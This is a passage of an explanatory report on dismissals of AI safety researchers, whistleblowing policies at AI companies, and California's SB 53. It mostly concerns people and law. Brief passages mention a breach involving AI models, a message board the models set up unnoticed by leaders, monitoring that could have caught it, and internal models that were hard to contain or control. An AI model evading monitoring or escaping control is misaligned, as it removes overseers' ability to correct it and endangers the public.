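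The letter calls the three "apparent whistleblowers", but they say they were doing their jobs with outside colleagues and that OpenAI changed its position on what those jobs allowed. They do not claim to have exposed wrongdoing. The difference may matter later, because laws that protect people who report dangers may not cover research collaboration.

The lawmakers also describe two other OpenAI employees who, months before the Hugging Face breach, warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The letter takes this account from the *New York Times*, so it is still an allegation. If the two employees still work at OpenAI and their careers have not suffered, that would be some evidence that people there can safely deliver unwelcome warnings.

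Representative Casar had already led dozens of members of Congress in a letter to OpenAI and Anthropic on 10 August. Both companies replied, but in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), he complained that neither had provided the transparency the members had asked for. According to the October letter, OpenAI's reply did not mention the two employees' warnings.

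By early December, three weeks after the deadline, no public reply from OpenAI to the October letter from members of Congress had come to light. A company does not have to answer such a letter. No lawsuit by the researchers had come to light either.

Based on what is public so far, OpenAI might have acted because of a real breach, irritation with three difficult colleagues, or both. The company could most easily resolve the doubt, because it knows which document it thinks involved a breach and the researchers say they don't. Its reluctance to do so is only mildly suspicious, since many employers refuse to discuss individual dismissals even when they have nothing to hide.

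### The executive who opposed adult content

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president of product policy, lost her job in early January 2026. She had opposed "adult mode", a planned feature that would let adults have sexual conversations with ChatGPT. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that she doubted the company could keep such material away from teenagers and thought its defences against child-exploitation content were too weak.

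OpenAI reportedly fired a policy executive who had opposed its chatbot's "adult mode," and gave sex discrimination against a male colleague as the reason. She told a newspaper, "The allegation that I discriminated against anyone is absolutely false" (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI policy exec who opposed chatbot’s “adult mode” reportedly fired*). Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026) notes that the company praised her in its statement. OpenAI also said that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

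This case differs from the October dismissals because the alleged misconduct was not part of her safety work. A discrimination case also needs a colleague to complain, which a breach of a vague confidentiality rule does not, so the company is less likely to have invented the reason. It could still have exaggerated it, since a company may investigate a complaint against a troublesome executive more eagerly than the same complaint against a popular one.

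The most useful fact would be the date of the complaint. If the colleague complained before Beiermeister began to argue against adult mode, the case is much less likely to have begun as retaliation. If he complained afterwards, outsiders would want to know whether anyone encouraged him to, and how OpenAI had dealt with other executives accused of discrimination. None of this is public, and the company has a decent reason to keep some of it private, to protect the interests of the man who complained.

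### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over notes he had sent to outside researchers. He had already sent the board a memo about weak security.

Unlike the other cases, Aschenbrenner's account includes a direct statement of motive. He says OpenAI told him that the security memo was why this was "a firing and not a warning". Mowshowitz concluded that if this was true, OpenAI had in effect admitted to punishing a whistleblower and keeping important information from its board. When Mowshowitz wrote this in June 2024, he had seen no denial. OpenAI later said that the concerns had not led to Aschenbrenner's departure.

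If OpenAI did say this, the remark nearly settles whether the case meets the test, because it means that the leak alone would have earned Aschenbrenner a warning and that he was dismissed because of the candid memo. But the only public evidence for the remark is his memory of it. Notes from the meeting would be stronger evidence than everything else either side has published.

OpenAI dismissed a second researcher, Pavel Izmailov, at the same time, also for alleged leaking. Because he too had spent time on the safety team, his dismissal is weak evidence that the company was enforcing its rule evenly. Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, could not establish what information either man allegedly leaked.

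A third possible motive is punishing support for the failed attempt to remove Altman five months earlier. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in that attempt, and The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* connects the dismissals with the power struggle. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that before his dismissal a company lawyer had asked him whether he and his team were loyal, and what he had been doing while the board was trying to remove Altman. Dismissing someone for taking the board's side isn't necessarily punishing candour about safety, though colleagues who share that person's views on safety may not see much difference.

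### Google's ethics team in 2020 and 2021

The oldest and best-documented case is that of Timnit Gebru, who led Google's AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell. In late 2020, Google asked her to withdraw a paper she had co-written on the dangers of large language models, or to remove the names of the company's employees from it. She set out conditions for staying and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google could not meet them. She also sent colleagues an email that criticised how the company treated women and minorities. Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her.

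Much of the evidence came out within days because people published the emails. Google told Gebru in its written reply that it was speeding up her departure because parts of a critical message she had sent to colleagues were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. The message was mainly about discrimination, and the dispute over the paper was only part of it.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said that the paper had reached reviewers a day before its deadline, although they needed two weeks, and that it ignored relevant research. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. If his experience was typical, Google held Gebru to a rule that it did not usually enforce.

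Mitchell then used a script to search her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked her out of its systems in January 2021 and dismissed her in February, saying she had seriously breached its security rules by copying confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. A company might dismiss anyone for that, but Google might have looked less closely at her files if she had not spent two months criticising it in public.

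Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) places these events in a longer pattern, in which executives support a safety or ethics team for a while, then lose interest and cut its funding. Staff then speak out, and the company eliminates the team in a reorganisation. If this pattern is typical, a dismissal may end a conflict that began years earlier, and looking only at the weeks around it will miss most of what happened.

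### Why a fair dismissal can still silence people

Motives are hard to establish partly because several people usually take part in a dismissal. An executive who resents a researcher can suggest that the security team investigate them. The investigators may then act honestly, find a real breach and recommend dismissal to a manager who knows nothing about the resentment. Everyone who signs the papers can truthfully deny retaliating. The useful evidence in such a case is who asked for the investigation, which companies almost never publish.

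Colleagues who see only that someone was dismissed have to guess why. In the earlier example, an employee had $2 million at stake and a one-in-twenty chance of changing the decision. Suppose staff in that position think speaking up carries a 30% risk of punishment if a recent dismissal was retaliation, and 5% if it was deserved. If they consider both explanations equally likely, they will treat the risk as 17.5% and speak up only if changing the decision is worth more than $7 million to them. If they knew the dismissal was deserved, that threshold would be $2 million. A company that dismissed someone for good reason therefore discourages staff from speaking up as much as one that retaliated, until it can convince them that the dismissal was deserved.

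The way OpenAI investigated could itself discourage employees from messaging outside researchers, including those the company has invited to examine it. Even an employee who has never leaked anything may not want to hand an employer a phone full of private messages, and the easiest way to avoid that is to stop sending them.

Korbak and colleagues say that people they used to work with have become afraid to speak. Wang wrote that the message to everyone still at OpenAI was that "you could be next, without being told why". They have reason to know, but they no longer work there and also have reason to think the worst. David Robinson criticised OpenAI publicly the same month, but he had already resigned, so his criticism doesn't show that people still there felt free to speak.

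Two years before the dismissals of October 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune of a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of human-level AI. He blamed the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying staff. So even if people at OpenAI speak less openly now, it would be hard to tell how much of that is due to the dismissals.

### Records that would settle the question

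The easiest improvement would be for the company to write down its reason before dismissing someone. A short notice would name the rule allegedly broken, the date, the document or message involved, and any earlier warnings. The company would give copies to the employee, who would have a few days to answer, and to someone outside the management chain. This record would prevent the company from substituting a better reason later and the employee from falsely claiming to have heard nothing. It would also make it easy to check Korbak's complaint that he received nothing in writing.

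The most valuable record would be a list of every suspected breach of the information rules, showing who requested each investigation, its findings and any penalty. An outside reviewer could then compare how the company treated people who had raised concerns with how it treated others. Suppose the list contained 40 breaches of similar seriousness, 10 by people who had raised concerns and 30 by others. If the company had dismissed five of the ten and three of the thirty, a gap at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance only about 1.5% of the time. The list has to include people who kept their jobs, because a reviewer who saw only three dismissals could learn very little.

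The reviewer would also need to see the investigations that found nothing, to check whether the company had searched mainly its critics' phones.

A board committee could also review the dismissal of any safety researcher before it took effect, much as the Basel principles give a bank's board a say over the dismissal of its chief risk officer. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, to which the three researchers addressed their letter, among others, would be suitable. It could still read the file, interview both sides and publish a few sentences on whether the company would have dismissed an employee for the same conduct if they had not spoken out. Someone other than OpenAI's managers would need to compile the file. Privacy would be less of an obstacle than usual if the researchers agreed to the review, and Balesni has already invited the company to write to them with any specific concerns.

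Lawsuits can force companies to hand over emails and personnel files, but they take years, and many end in settlements that keep the evidence private. In the meantime, one missing record in each case would do more than further statements from either side:

| Person and company | Candid act | Company's reason | Person's answer | Most useful missing record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak, OpenAI, 2026 | Worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation | Mishandled sensitive information | Talking to METR was his job | The messages OpenAI objects to |
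| Mikita Balesni, OpenAI, 2026 | Sought commitments across companies to keep models monitorable | Mishandled sensitive information | Leaders knew, and he removed sensitive details | What directors and executives had approved |
| Jasmine Wang, OpenAI, 2026 | Called for slower AI development | Mishandled sensitive information | Opened one email by accident and reported it | IT requests, email logs and details of any other breach |
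| Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI, 2026 | Opposed adult mode | Sex discrimination | Denies it entirely | The date of the complaint |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | Sent the board a memo on weak security | Leaked a document | The document was harmless and the memo decided the penalty | Notes of the dismissal meeting |
| Timnit Gebru, Google, 2020 | Wrote a critical paper and a critical email | She resigned, and the email was unfit for a manager | She never resigned | Review records for other papers |
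| Margaret Mitchell, Google, 2021 | Criticised Google's treatment of Gebru | Copied confidential files and private data | She was looking for evidence of discrimination | Penalties for others who copied files |

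## Do internal reporting channels work?

Employees who are worried about an AI model may write to a manager, call a hotline or ask for a board committee to review it. People outside the company may hear if an employee is dismissed, but they usually don't hear about the reports that came before. A reporting channel works if staff use it, if their reports sometimes change decisions, and if they don't suffer for making them. No leading AI company publishes figures on any of this, so the evidence comes from the companies' written policies, research on other industries and a few cases reported in the press.

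### What the companies have published

OpenAI was the first leading AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024, a few months after the scandal over its exit agreements. AIWI and more than 35 other signatories have since campaigned for every leading AI company to publish its policy, and then regular figures on how many reports it receives and their outcomes. Anthropic published a policy in December 2025, and in January 2026 OpenAI replaced its three-page document with a 13-page one. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version at least partly met 8 of the group's 13 recommendations, though OpenAI said it had begun the revision before seeing them.

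The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates the policies of nine companies against 29 criteria, using evidence up to early June:

| Company | What outsiders can read | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its scaling policy | 5.7 |
| Google | A code of conduct | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | The full policy | 5.4 |
| Meta | A code of conduct and a harassment policy | 4.7 |
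| xAI | A statement that staff have protections | 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | A code of ethics | 0.5 |
| Mistral | A statement that a policy exists | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | Nothing | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | Nothing | 0.0 |

Google's score rests largely on its answers to the institute's questionnaire, which a job applicant can't check against any published policy. The order of the top three also means little, because the institute gave OpenAI no points for letting investigators talk to an anonymous reporter, although OpenAI's policy describes exactly that. Full marks on that criterion would raise OpenAI's score to about 5.6.

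OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company, but it mentions former employees only in an appendix for the European Union. It separates misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, from "AI safety concerns", which include any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers or society. This scope is much broader than that of Anthropic's policy, which deals with suspected breaches of the company's scaling policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) called the policy partial for that reason.

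OpenAI's policy is weakest on the concern a risk team is most likely to have, which is that a system card misleads the public or that managers held back a test result. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI two points out of ten for protecting reports of this kind, and gave Anthropic, Google and Meta full marks. An OpenAI employee could probably argue that a misleading system card is a safety concern, but the policy should cover such reports explicitly.

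OpenAI also handles the two categories differently. It aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and assigns an investigator, who gathers documents, interviews people and then agrees the outcome with "the appropriate manager". When someone raises a safety concern, the compliance team consults experts and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may conclude that they are, or pass the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Under the policy, this process "is not considered a formal investigation".

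If an employee reports a colleague for padding an expense claim, an investigator looks into it, but a report that a model is too dangerous to release only leads to a discussion. There is a decent reason for this difference, since a dispute about how dangerous a model is may involve no wrongdoing.

OpenAI's compliance team decides whether a safety concern reaches the board. AIWI found no right of appeal and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome. Anthropic's directors, by contrast, receive quarterly updates on every report under its policy, so a manager can't withhold one as unimportant. California law now sets minimum standards for internal reporting channels.

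### What they promise against retaliation

OpenAI's definition of retaliation covers isolating someone or singling them out, as well as dismissing them. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management", but a manager who was retaliating would describe their actions that way. Staff may go to regulators or Congress without telling the company first. That permission does not cover outside assessors such as METR, and the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI no points for protecting reports to outside safety bodies, while Anthropic and Google got ten. The gap became important in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed Korbak and Balesni after objecting to their outside contacts.

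The policy also lists "using non-approved communication channels" among its examples of misconduct. This rule may explain OpenAI's interest in the researchers' Signal chats, although the company has not publicly cited it.

OpenAI may contact people who report concerns 30 to 45 days after closing certain kinds of case, including complaints of retaliation, to ask if they need support or have suffered for speaking up. This will catch immediate retaliation but probably miss a manager who waits for the next pay review or reorganisation, which may be six months away. The institute looks for at least 12 months of monitoring, and none of the nine companies scored any points for it.

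OpenAI told the institute that it no longer uses non-disparagement clauses except where both sides agree not to criticise each other. According to an accompanying policy summary (OpenAI, 2026), it still forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects. AIWI warns that staff may be unable to enforce a company's own promises in court, because American employment contracts usually let employers dismiss staff at will.

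A company's behavior can differ from its written policy. Meta got full marks for listing the kinds of retaliation it prohibits. But it is also enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy who wrote a critical memoir. She faces a $50,000 fine for each breach.

### What happens when people use a hotline

Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School tested whether corporate hotlines work in practice by contacting those of about 250 companies, as an employee with a problem might. In *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), he reported that about a fifth had some obstacle to reporting. Nobody has published a similar test of the AI companies' hotlines, though it would be cheap to run.

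The longest-running figures on who speaks up come from the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American nonprofit that surveys employees across industries. In 2017, 47% of its American respondents had seen misconduct, 69% of those had reported it, and 44% of those who reported it said they had suffered retaliation. In 2020 the figures were 49%, 86% and 79%. That works out to about 143 of every 1,000 respondents saying they had suffered retaliation in 2017, and about 333 in 2020.

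Managers probably did not become so much more vindictive in three years. Surveys like these record what respondents consider retaliation, which may be a cold shoulder or a missed promotion, and small changes in the questions or the sample can change the results a lot. The Institute of Business Ethics in London got lower figures in its 2024 *Ethics at Work* survey of 16 countries. About a quarter of employees had been aware of misconduct, roughly two-thirds of them had spoken up, and nearly half of those who spoke up said they had suffered for it. Even the lowest of these estimates suggests that the 10% chance of punishment in the earlier example of the employee with $2 million at stake was optimistic, although few of the people surveyed can have lost anything like that much.

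Most people report a problem to their employer first. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays rewards to people whose tips lead to large penalties, and it has reported that about three-quarters of recipients had first raised the problem inside their company. AIWI found that the people in six well-known cases from AI and other technology companies all raised the problem internally before going outside, and that some change at the company followed each time.

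When a company fixes a problem that an employee reports, there is usually no SEC award and no famous whistleblower, so both samples consist almost entirely of cases where internal reporting failed. The two figures therefore don't show how often internal channels fail, but they do suggest that a company normally gets a chance to act before an outsider hears of the problem.

AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which people who reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. Because nearly everyone reports internally, this statistic is compatible with internal reporting being the safer choice. Suppose 1,000 people raise concerns, 950 of them only inside the company, and 100 later bring a retaliation case. If 90 of the 100 cases come from the internal group, 9.5% of those who stayed inside brought a case, compared with 20%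 of the 50 who went outside.

### Why more reports can be a good sign

Accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch obtained records of nearly two million reports at more than a thousand listed American companies from a firm that runs the companies' hotlines. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), they found that companies whose staff used the hotline more went on to face fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. A company one standard deviation higher in hotline use had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid about 20% less to settle them.

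This is not surprising, because the number of reports depends on how willing people are to report as well as on how many problems there are. If one company has 60 serious problems and its staff report 70% of them, it receives 42 reports. If another has 100 and its staff report 20%, it receives 20. A board that compared the totals would worry more about the first company, even though managers there don't know about 18 problems and managers at the second don't know about 80.

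Stubben and Welch did not assign hotlines at random, so good management may explain both the reports and the lack of lawsuits. Lawsuits are also a better measure of success for fraud than for AI risk. A company that ignores a warning about accounting will often end up in court within a few years, but it may be lucky enough to avoid consequences for a long time after ignoring one about a dangerous model.

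A sudden rise in reports can mean that staff trust the channel more or that something has gone badly wrong. Directors can partly distinguish the two by looking at the share of reports that are anonymous, which should fall as trust grows, and the share that investigators confirm. Microsoft, Siemens and Volkswagen publish annual whistleblowing statistics. All nine AI companies scored zero for measuring how well their reporting systems work.

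### Surveys of AI company staff

AIWI says on its campaign page that it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their companies' whistleblowing policies. The page includes no percentage, and people willing to talk to a whistleblower support group are probably more distrustful than their colleagues.

The group has also designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI. The questions cover what concerns staff have, what stops them from speaking and how their company handles a report. No results had come to light by early December 2026. The answers may not be representative, because taking part is voluntary and every question is optional. People with a grievance are more likely to answer, while the most frightened may stay away. The invitation could put them off, because AIWI promises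 in it to collect no metadata but says further down the same page that it monitors "metadata on survey completion" to detect fakes. To keep impostors out, AIWI also relies partly on trivia that only insiders should know.

Older evidence is even weaker. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, described a report commissioned by the US government that found serious worries about safety among workers at leading AI companies. This is evidence that some staff were concerned, but it doesn't show how many tried to raise their concerns.

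A survey by Writer, a company that sells AI tools, covered 2,400 executives and employees at businesses that use AI. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports that three in ten employees did not feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour because they feared retaliation, while 90% of executives believed that staff were comfortable raising concerns. Because the survey covered customers of AI companies and its sponsor has a commercial interest, the percentages are weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic. The gap still suggests that when managers fill in a questionnaire about their company's reporting culture, they may overestimate how safe staff feel.

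The Future of Life Institute would like to see a survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. A company-wide average could hide the risk team's answers, which matter most here. If a company employs 5,000 people and 100 of them assess risk, it could report 98% agreement even if every member of the risk team disagreed. Someone outside the company would need to run the survey and publish the risk team's answers separately, or combine them with answers from risk teams at other companies if the team is so small that readers could identify individuals.

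### A warning that reached the top

The two OpenAI employees whose warnings the House Democrats raised in October had reported their concerns internally, as most policies ask. They emailed top executives about the weak monitoring months before the Hugging Face breach, and executives answered that the tests had to move fast to keep the release on schedule, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The Straits Times, 2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* investigation. The employees told the *New York Times* that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards (passage reproduced in Marcus, 2026, *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*).

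Unlike Aschenbrenner's account, this one doesn't depend only on memory, because reporters saw the messages. No published account suggests that OpenAI punished either employee. The chance of punishment (*q* in the earlier condition for speaking up) may have been low, but the chance that a warning would change anything (*p*) turned out to be zero.

The failure also differs from the one in May, when staff noticed the models' message board but the people in charge never learned of it. A better hotline would not have helped this time, because a hotline is meant to get messages past managers who would block them, and the people at the top had already read this message.

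OpenAI's formal procedure for safety concerns might not have helped either. The compliance team would have asked whether the right decision makers had enough information. Those were presumably the top executives, and the emails had already informed them, so the team could have closed the case without anyone asking whether the decision was safe. To change the outcome, the warning would have had to reach someone who could overrule the executives, most likely the Safety and Security Committee. It isn't publicly known whether the committee saw it.

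OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising them, according to a Chinese summary of the investigation, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026). He added that OpenAI needed to improve its safety work faster. The summary also reports that outside researchers found ways to read employees' internal messages and the company's source code, and that OpenAI did not take the researchers' reports seriously at first. Employees said that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, make most day-to-day security decisions.

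Some evidence suggests the two employees were right about monitoring. Constantin reports that in October 2026 OpenAI ran its new monitoring software on a replay of the breach, and the software raised the alarm more than 30 hours ahead. But OpenAI built that software after the breach, when it knew what to look for, so the monitoring the two employees had in mind months earlier might have caught less.

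The executives may receive dozens of warnings a year, most of which come to nothing, and a company that stopped for each of them would never release a model, so it is easy to judge them unfairly in hindsight. Still, it is hard to defend telling staff that there isn't time when executives could explain why they think a warning is mistaken or, if they accept it but think the risk is worth taking, record that decision under their own names.

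A company could show whether this case was typical by publishing how many safety concerns staff raised in a year, how many led to a change, and how often executives rejected one because of cost or timing. A company that rejected most concerns might have received weak ones, so an outside reviewer would need to read a random sample. A year later, the reviewer could also check which of the staff who raised concerns had left or missed a promotion.

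### Opinions and findings

AI company staff do speak openly about danger in general. In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter warning that AI development might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing" AI development in case the world needs them, though people often describe the letter as a call to slow down. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the text and an early count of signatures by company. The count includes 546 people at Anthropic (9.8% of staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google and DeepMind (1.9%), with percentages based on rough headcounts from LinkedIn.

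The letter is good evidence that people who work at these companies can say publicly that the technology may become uncontrollable, but much weaker evidence that they can safely criticise their employer. Anthropic's chief executive signed it, as did OpenAI's chief research officer and its head of safety, and both companies endorsed it, so employees who signed were agreeing with their leaders. The letter contained no accusations against managers and revealed no test results.

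Jacob Coxon went further, but he resigned from Anthropic to do it. He had spent three years in total as a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and on 8 September 2026 he wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Their replies are better evidence of open speech than the letter, because they endorsed direct criticism of their own company while still working there. It would be useful to know whether doing so affects their careers.

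Coxon made a serious but general charge about the companies' priorities and the speed of the race. Fortune's account of his posts mentions no particular model that failed a test and no misleading sentence in a risk report. Executives can answer a general charge by saying that they share the concern, as Anthropic and OpenAI often do. A specific finding is harder to deal with because it may delay a launch, it usually rests on confidential evidence, and a colleague is often responsible for the decision it criticises.

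The more specific warnings came from employees who did not give their names. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many people at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released, and that those models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. The employees who had emailed OpenAI's executives about monitoring also spoke to the press anonymously.

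Fear of retaliation is only one explanation for why staff speak to the press anonymously. Confidentiality agreements forbid them to discuss unreleased models, so even someone whose manager welcomed criticism would have to stay anonymous. A few press stories also can't show what staff say in meetings, where specific findings should be raised first and some specific criticism may be routine and effective.

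Two Anthropic employees reviewed the company's pilot report on sabotage risk under their own names, but the company had invited the review, so writing it took less courage than an unrequested one would have. No current employee of a leading AI company is publicly known to have said, uninvited and under their own name, that a particular risk assessment was wrong, and to have kept the same job a year later.

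## Does the law protect AI safety staff who report concerns?

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. A company can release a very dangerous AI model without breaking any law, so an employee who warns about it may have no legal protection.

A report is a protected disclosure if the law forbids the employer to punish the person who made it. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the United States has no single federal law on protected disclosures. The act that protects federal government employees covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, even if nothing illegal has happened, but it does not cover private companies. Federal laws for the private sector deal with particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and most states, though not New York, protect only reports of illegal acts.

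A legislature can close this gap by protecting people who report danger, or by making more of the dangerous conduct illegal so that ordinary whistleblower law covers reports of it. California did some of both in 2025.

### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text of the law, which applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year count as large developers and have extra duties.

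The law gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Risk teams clearly qualify, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a court could read the phrase broadly enough to include everyone who works on information security, or narrowly enough to exclude much of a safety team. On a narrow reading, a researcher who notices a model behaving strangely might not qualify, because managing that danger is someone else's job.

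A covered employee may report that a catastrophic risk has put the public in "specific and substantial danger" if she has reasonable cause to believe it, even if she turns out to be wrong. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. LawAI points out that even a very large cyberattack would not count if a human directed it.

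This threshold is hard to apply to an uncertain danger. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 1% chance that a model will help someone kill 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 100, but the most likely number is zero. The law does not set how probable a disaster must be before the risk is "material", so she would have to guess whether a court would consider this one material.

A covered employee may report a concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress.

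Covered employees may also report violations of SB 53, which will probably be more useful to a risk team. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. No developer covered by SB 53 may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, though a statement made reasonably and in good faith is not a violation. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, already protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law. Someone outside the risk team can therefore report a misleading system card to the authorities without showing that 50 lives are in danger.

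Requiring companies to comply with their published frameworks also gives them a reason to write vaguer ones, because it is hard to show that a company has violated a vague commitment. SB 53 limits this slightly by requiring large developers to publish any material change to their framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports from covered employees. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports and responses with their officers and directors every quarter, except with anyone the report accuses. A compliance team therefore can't decide on its own to keep a report from the directors.

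LawAI found that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. An employee with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under this section if the company identified and dismissed her. The law does not explicitly forbid a company to try to identify her, which may be easier if only a few people know about a particular test.

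An employee who wins in court can recover her lawyers' fees. Before the trial, the court can also order the company to stop retaliating if there is reasonable cause to believe it broke the law. The court must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues, and the order stays in force during an appeal. Such an order may be the most valuable remedy in the law, because the court can issue it while the warning still matters. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, a hundredth of the maximum for a misleading statement.

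SB 53 does not protect contractors or outside evaluators. An earlier version of the bill would have covered contractors, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of reports from covered employees, which may show whether anyone uses the law.

### Mixed motives and the burden of proof

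An employee who sues under SB 53 must first show that her report was probably a "contributing factor" in her punishment. The company then has to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons even if she had not reported anything. That is a much higher standard than "more likely than not".

These two steps can decide a case in which the company had both a lawful and an unlawful reason for a dismissal. Suppose it dismisses a researcher who criticised a risk report internally and also sent a document to an outsider without permission. The evidence suggests a 70% chance that the criticism played some part, and a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed a colleague who had not criticised the report for the same breach. If the researcher had to prove that she would have kept her job had she not criticised the report, she would lose, because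 the chance of that is only 40%. She would win under the contributing-factor test, because she has shown that her criticism probably contributed and the company's 60% falls short of clear and convincing evidence. Courts do not put an exact number on that standard, but 75% is a reasonable guess.

A company accused of retaliation will struggle to defend itself in court if it has no records showing how it treated staff who broke the same rule but had not raised concerns. Outsiders cannot check those records in public disputes such as the one over OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026.

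The leading case on this test involved Trevor Murray, whose job resembled an AI risk analyst's. He wrote research reports on mortgage securities for customers of the bank UBS, and federal rules required him to certify that the reports were independent and reflected his own views. In December 2011 and January 2012, he told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to skew the reports. The supervisor told him not to alienate the desk and to write what the business wanted. UBS fired Murray about a month after his second complaint, even though he had recently received a strong performance review.

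Murray sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which has the same two steps as SB 53, and a jury awarded him $903,300. An appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial court had not required the jury to find that UBS acted with "retaliatory intent". The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024). An employee must show that the report contributed to the dismissal, but need not prove retaliatory intent. The company's defence depends on whether it would have dismissed an otherwise identical employee who had not made a report.

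The ruling helps AI safety staff because a manager can punish someone for a report without feeling any hostility. If an executive fired a researcher because he sincerely thought her complaints made her a poor fit for the team, his lack of hostility would be no defence.

Murray then lost again on a narrower point. The trial judge's instructions let jurors find for him if his complaints "tended to affect" UBS's decision, however slightly. The Second Circuit's *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025) held that the complaints must have helped to cause the dismissal, and ordered a new trial over one judge's dissent. According to *Murray v. UBS Securities Petition* (2025), eight other federal appeals courts use the broader definition. The Second Circuit's own list of such decisions includes one from the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case again in November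 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), so the appeals courts still disagree.

During the original trial, jurors asked whether "UBS" meant the person who made the final decision or everyone who had contributed to it. The judge told them to consider whether anyone who knew about the complaints had affected the decision because of those complaints. On the Second Circuit's stricter view, that person's influence must have helped bring about the dismissal. The jurors' question also arises when a resentful executive prompts an investigation but someone else signs the dismissal.

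The rules required Murray's reports to be independent, so he could report the traders' pressure itself as a violation. SB 53 has no such rule for AI risk teams, so an executive can press an analyst to soften a draft without violating the act, as long as what the company publishes is not misleading.

### What a stock-market listing changes

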